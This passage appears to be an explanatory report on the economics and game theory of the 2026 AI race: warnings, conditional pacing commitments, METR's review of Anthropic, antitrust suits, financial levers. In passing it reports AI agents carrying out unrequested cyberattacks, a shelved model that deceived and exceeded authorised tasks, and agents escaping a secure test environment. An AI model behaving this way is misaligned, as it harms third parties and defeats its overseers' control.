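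Confidential reports to defenders can reduce pursuit without reducing the number of findings that labs report. Suppose a lab in the example can choose between a public warning worth 2.4 and a confidential report worth 2.2 because it reaches fewer defenders. Some advanced labs switch to confidential reports. A public warning still has a 50% chance of coming from an advanced lab, but the chance that a public warning triggers pursuit falls from 60% to 10%. If the rival responded more often, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and a public warning would give the rival no reason to pursue. Because warnings are now less likely to trigger pursuit, labs report 45% of their dangerous findings instead of 29%. The chance that a dangerous finding leads to pursuit falls from 17.3% to 3.7%.

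The rival doesn't see confidential reports in this model, so leaks would weaken the benefit. The public doesn't see them either, so customers or investors might underestimate the danger.

### Which news slows a race

The table below draws on this section's models to sort the news that AI companies receive. Entries marked "model" follow directly from one of the models, and entries marked "inference" extend a model's result to a case it did not cover.

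| News | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customers buy less than companies expected | Slows the race | Inference |
| Borrowing becomes more expensive | Slows companies that need outside money | Inference |
| A trailing rival has a setback | Makes the leader more careful | Model |
| The leader has a setback that narrows its lead | Makes the leader less careful | Model |
| A rival makes an advance that others could match | Speeds up the race | Model |
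| A rival gains a lead that nobody can close | Slows the race | Model |
| Researchers find a danger that reveals no lab's progress | Slows the race | Inference |
| A lab warns of danger in its own model | Could do either | Model |
| An outsider assesses a lab's progress | Could do either | Inference |

Weak demand is probably the most reliable thing that slows a race, because it makes the prize smaller for every company. In the Tullock contest, halving the prize halves every budget, whatever the companies believe about one another. An early sign of weak demand might be a fall in the prices at which Oracle's customers renew contracts for old processors. But such evidence slows the race only if companies believe it. The telecoms boom continued for about two years after accurate figures for internet traffic became public.

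Higher borrowing costs would affect companies less evenly, because labs, neoclouds and Oracle depend on new money far more than Microsoft does. Microsoft might even build more if its rivals' cancelled orders made chips cheaper. Interest rates are also public, so even a small rise could end a boom if investors expected one another to pull back and all did so at once.

A rival's setback affects caution and spending differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader chooses more safety when everyone knows the rival has fallen behind. In the Tullock contest, however, if one of several similar companies cuts its budget, the others raise theirs. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a laggard with little capability, or with only moderate hostility towards the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors,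 the same work also found that a wider gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high. A setback could therefore calm a race between companies but make one between hostile states riskier.

In at least one real case, a lab responded quickly to news of a rival's advance. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI moved researchers and computing power to that problem, but this does not show that a lab would build more data centres in response to such news.

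The evidence about warnings is weaker. Shortly after Anthropic's announcement in April, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted cybersecurity experts access to its models. But the programme had been running since February, and widening access for defenders isn't the same as rushing to develop a stronger model. Anthropic had also published benchmark results with its warning, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning itself.

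If academics found a danger in every company's models, the finding would give no information about who was ahead. In Ding's model, a rival would then consider only the extra risk and be less inclined to rush. Tan's prediction that an accident could speed up a race applies to players who already assume their opponent will deploy.

### METR's redacted review of Anthropic

An outside assessment can reveal progress, danger and trustworthiness at the same time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

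Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

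Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying these confidential details could help competitors move faster. The redactions may have kept its methods secret, but competitors still learned how fast Anthropic was improving. In Ding's model, news of progress that a rival can match triggers pursuit. A competitor that now believes AI can double the pace of research also has a reason to buy more computing for its own AI researchers. Investors might conclude that the prize is larger, which would raise every company's budget in the Tullock contest. These effects are inferred, and no company has announced that it changed its plans because of the assessment.

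Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's assessment "updated many towards shorter timelines", although he had expected most of it himself. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) He reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. News stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also brought the estimate to people who don't follow AI research closely. Share prices don't show how investors reacted, because METR published the assessment on 5 November, the day technology shares fell sharply for other reasons.

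The assessment could also make restraint easier by showing outsiders what a company has not told them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same document. Competitors that could rely on such checks would notice a hidden lead sooner, and hidden leads can undermine pacing.

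METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic makes its reassurances more believable. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that an earlier model posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because of the redactions, readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

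METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The answer would have been useful to a competitor deciding whether to slow down. Knowing that Anthropic is moving twice as fast gives a competitor a reason to hurry. But evidence that Anthropic was shifting computing towards safety could have given it a reason to do the same, without revealing much about how to build a better model.

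## What commitments and rules could make spending slower or safer?

A company that sees a rival shift computing power towards safety may want to do the same but fear being the only one to slow down. A conditional commitment can remove that fear, because the company promises to slow down if enough of its rivals do and otherwise keeps racing.

### Promises that take effect together

In the two-company game, a company earns 1 if it holds back while its rival races, and 4 if both race. A conditional commitment, which binds a company only if its rival also signs, removes the risk of earning 1. If the rival refuses to sign, both race and the company earns 4, as it would have anyway. If both sign, each earns 10. If outside checks reduce each signatory's payoff by 0.5, signing is worthwhile when the company thinks its rival is more than about 8% likely to sign. Without such a commitment, holding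 back makes sense only if the company thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to hold back too.

In the assurance game, a promise to slow down is enough if each company can tell whether the other has kept it, because a company that broke the promise would earn 8 instead of 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the promise earns 12 instead of 10, so the companies also need enforcement. The penalty must be more than 2, or more than 4 if inspectors catch only half of all breaches.

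Fast detection can also help deter cheating. If the rival resumes racing as soon as it notices, the cheater earns 12 a year until then and 4 a year afterwards. Over one year, cheating earns more than complying only if it stays secret for more than nine months, though it would be more tempting if the cheater's lead lasted beyond discovery.

With more companies, each may need a different amount of reassurance. Suppose five labs set these conditions:

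| Lab | Other labs that must slow down first or at the same time |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 3 |
| E | 4 |

All five labs slow down if they publish commitments that take effect together, but nobody starts if each waits to see the others slow down. The agreement survives if E refuses to join, because the other four still meet one another's conditions. But an agreement can fail because of one lab that is neither the largest nor the most reluctant. If C refuses, E no longer has four partners and drops out. D then has only two partners and drops out, followed by B, which has one, and A is left with none.

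A company could also pause first and resume if nobody follows. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) recommends this, and recommends that the company move its researchers to safety and product work during the pause. In the two-company game, a company that tries pausing for a tenth of a year loses 0.3 if its rival ignores the pause and gains 5.1 if the rival joins in for the rest of the year. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins is above about 6%.

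Irving also argues that a conditional pause is not always easier for a company to accept than an unconditional one. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams, but one that makes a conditional promise must judge whether its rivals have met the condition. He thinks companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. For example, if a rival stops its largest training run but starts ten smaller ones, it is hard to say whether that counts as a pause.

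### The campaign to pace the frontier

Employees of AI companies began the campaign of 2026. In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. John Schulman, chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favours slowing down learns from such a letter that many others do too, and that they also know this about each other.

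On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

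Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The slowdown itself depended largely on other companies and governments.

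Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. However, the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies nevertheless signed a safety accord, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord created no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help in an assurance game, where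 companies would hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same, but they would not stop a company that gained by racing while its rivals held back.

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the chief executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California, but they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the claims.

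American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, but a company may decide on its own to copy a rival. A conditional commitment such as "we will slow down if you do" is more reassuring when it is stated clearly and the rival clearly accepts it, but that also makes it look more like an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, whereas Altman said that companies need not wait for one. Most of the experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

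Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty. The plaintiffs say they do not object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law could also punish a company for breaking its promise, which is necessary to escape the prisoner's dilemma.

Some critics suspect such laws would mainly help the companies that already lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who both made this objection in 2026. The Tullock contest supports their suspicion, since four rivals that all halved their budgets would more than double their profits. Safety rules can also cost small companies proportionally more. If embedded evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be half the revenue of a lab that takes in $100 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate.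 Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, but a newcomer would then face the full cost just as it caught up.

A restriction can benefit companies and also protect the public, so the danger could still be real despite the objection. But the objection is a reason to let outsiders set the pace, and to check that any agreement limits dangerous research without also limiting sales or raising prices.

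### Statements, delays and budgets

A chief executive gives up very little by publicly supporting pacing, so that support reveals little about what the company will do. A costly signal is more informative if only a sincere company would find it worthwhile. Suppose a company gains 2 units of value when its rivals trust it to show restraint. By delaying six weeks, it loses 1 unit if it values the extra safety work and 3 if it does not. Both kinds of company will sign a statement supporting pacing, but only the first will delay.

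OpenAI gave up a planned October release when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. Two days before that report, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

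The decision shows that OpenAI would delay a product for safety, but it is weak evidence that the company would slow the race. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company interested only in profit might have shelved it too. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited only weeks.

Anthropic's signal that involved the greatest sacrifice came on 30 November, when it announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the delay as one of the company's voluntary steps and set out principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American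 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That work also protects Anthropic's business, so the delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Embedded evaluators could check, which would make such a delay a more useful signal to rivals.

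Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. How much a wait delays research depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the previous model did, a 14-day wait delays progress by only about 2.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 10 to 15 days.

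Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waits across six generations of models would give humanity only 84 extra days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happens during each wait. If research continued with the older models, the total in this example would be 14 days, or 42 if each new model doubled the speed of research. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not wait longer unless its competitors do the same, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should slow down unconditionally. That condition is more defensible to someone who thinks the companies are in an assurance game, provided Anthropic says exactly whose agreement it needs.

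The campaign does not appear to have changed any company's capital spending. When the four biggest spenders updated their forecasts in October, about six weeks after the chief executives' statements, only Microsoft lowered its forecast, and it did so because of late deliveries. The forecasts show that calls for pacing had not made companies expect to need less computing. They do not prove that the statements were insincere, because a company could slow its research while still building data centres for its customers.

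Investors did not clearly punish restraint either. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic made a record-breaking stock market debut in November, two months after Amodei's first essay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay. They had fallen below the $83 offering price a week earlier, so the rise may have been a recovery unrelated to the essay. Investors may also have expected rivals to slow down too, which would raise everyone's profits. The share price does not support the same article's interpretation of the 14-day wait as a sign of investor pressure.

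### Tools aimed at money

Governments and investors could instead change the beliefs or payoffs behind the spending.

Regulators could require each supplier to report how much of its revenue comes from customers it has funded, which would affect investors' beliefs about demand. Anthropic's commitment to AWS, for example, averages $2.5 billion a quarter, or about 5% of AWS's latest quarterly sales. That figure might reassure investors as easily as alarm them, but they would have less to guess about. A bad figure could also cause all of a lab's funders to pull out at once.

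A rule requiring companies to disclose their purchase commitments has a different drawback. It would be meant to calm investors, but it could encourage companies to rush into long contracts, because in the contest model a company gains from committing early only if its rivals can see that it has.

Bank regulators could make data centre loans more expensive by requiring banks to fund a larger part of each loan with shareholders' money. If shareholders want a 12% return and the bank's other funding costs 4%, raising the shareholders' part from 8% to 12% of the loan adds about 0.3 percentage points to the bank's cost of funding it. The bank would also be better able to survive a default, so its depositors and other lenders would have less reason to withdraw their money. For private credit funds, regulators could require enough notice of withdrawals for a fund to collect its loans before it repays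 investors.

Borrowers might move to lenders the rules do not cover. The rules would also hurt neoclouds and Oracle more than Microsoft, which can still fund construction from cash flow. In Caballero's model, even a small permanent rise in borrowing costs can eliminate the high level of capital, so limits on lending could prevent a productive build-out as well as a crash.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk before an accident happens. Suppose a lab has a 2% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage if it races and a 0.5% chance if it takes more care. A fair premium would be $200 million if it races and $50 million if it takes more care, a saving of $150 million a year. The insurer would have to pay for real accidents, unlike with deposit insurance, which can cost nothing because it removes the fear that causes bank runs.

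The saving is small compared with what a successful lab can earn, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Insurers also have little experience to draw on when estimating the risk. Liability without compulsory insurance has a similar limit, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for all the damage it has caused. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules alongside new regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

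A tax can reduce spending by making winning less valuable, but the effect depends on what companies can deduct. In the Tullock contest, a 30% tax on profit doesn't change spending if all companies, including the losers, can deduct everything they spend, because the tax reduces the benefit and the cost of each extra dollar equally. If the government instead takes 30% of the $100 billion prize and allows no deductions, the four companies cut their total spending from $75 billion to $52.5 billion.

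Sharing the prize has a similar effect. Suppose half of the $100 billion is divided equally among all four companies, including the winner. Only the other $50 billion depends on winning, so total spending falls to $37.5 billion. Unlike a promise to cut budgets, sharing gives each company its own reason to spend less, because it is competing for half as much. But someone has to enforce the sharing after the winner is known, and companies that contributed little may be rewarded. If AI creates large benefits that developers cannot charge for, a smaller prize could also cause them to invest too little in useful work.

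Shareholders can reduce spending by convincing managers that investors will punish overbuilding more than falling behind. A fund that owns shares in all four companies has more reason to try, because it gains nothing when one company wins at another's expense. But a fund that urged all four to cut back together could itself raise antitrust concerns, and Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders. Shareholders also tend to care about returns, so they may object to spending on safety as readily as to spending on data centres.

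### Would slower spending be safer?

Spending less on data centres may not slow progress proportionally, because better algorithms also make models more capable. The effect on safety also depends on why a company spends less. Anthropic chose its delay and moved staff to security, but a lab that ran out of money would face different choices.

Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on serving customers, $3.5 billion on developing models and $0.5 billion on safety research. If it had to save $1 billion, cutting service would reduce revenue immediately, and cutting development might discourage the investors it needs next year. Managers who fear for the lab's survival could eliminate all the safety research and still have to save another $0.5 billion. But customers may leave a lab whose models misbehave, so it has a commercial reason to keep at least some of that research. The leading labs were still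 growing in 2026, so there is little evidence from that year about which cuts they would make first.

A crash would also leave a lot of equipment behind. For example, data centres that cost $100 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run, and that last five years, need revenue of $40 billion a year to earn a 10% return. If their owner goes bankrupt and sells them for $30 billion, the buyer needs only $19 billion a year to earn the same return, so the price of computing could fall by half. Safety researchers could then afford more experiments, but so could careless developers that high prices had kept out. The low prices would last only a few years if companies stopped replacing worn-out chips.

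Some labs would probably fail or merge, leaving fewer, larger companies. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms put more of their resources into safety when they have fewer competitors. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions. An agreement would also be easier to reach and monitor with fewer companies. But the remaining companies might use their power to raise prices or resist regulation, and if only two closely matched companies were left, they could still skip precautions to beat each other.

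Decker opposes a pause by the leading companies because trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. The writer Scott Alexander has made a related argument against campaigns for companies to stop unilaterally. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring a pause that includes everyone, then a pause among the companies most concerned about safety, and, as a last resort, having those companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.

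In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this last plan is in practice the same as racing for national dominance, since in both cases people speed up because they consider themselves the good guys. Several companies can believe this at once, and each would then try to build a lead large enough to use for safety work, but none would get one. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

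Rivals in other countries make the same problem harder, because American law cannot bind them. If American companies were six months ahead and slowed to 80% of full speed while foreign companies continued at full speed, the lead would disappear after two and a half years. It would last longer if the foreign companies had been copying American advances, because they would have fewer to copy. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting chip exports while seeking safety agreements with China, and he welcomes the hotline the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents. Export controls could make a slowdown safer for American companies, but they might also convince China that the United States wanted to win the race rather than slow it, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

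Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that even a clumsy slowdown is worth it, because stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little, and people probably wouldn't forget how to start again. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone within three years, so he puts more weight on keeping careful companies ahead. Their disagreement depends on whether safety research lacks time or money. A slowdown helps if researchers already have the staff and computing power they need, but it could do harm if it also takes away the revenue that funds their work.
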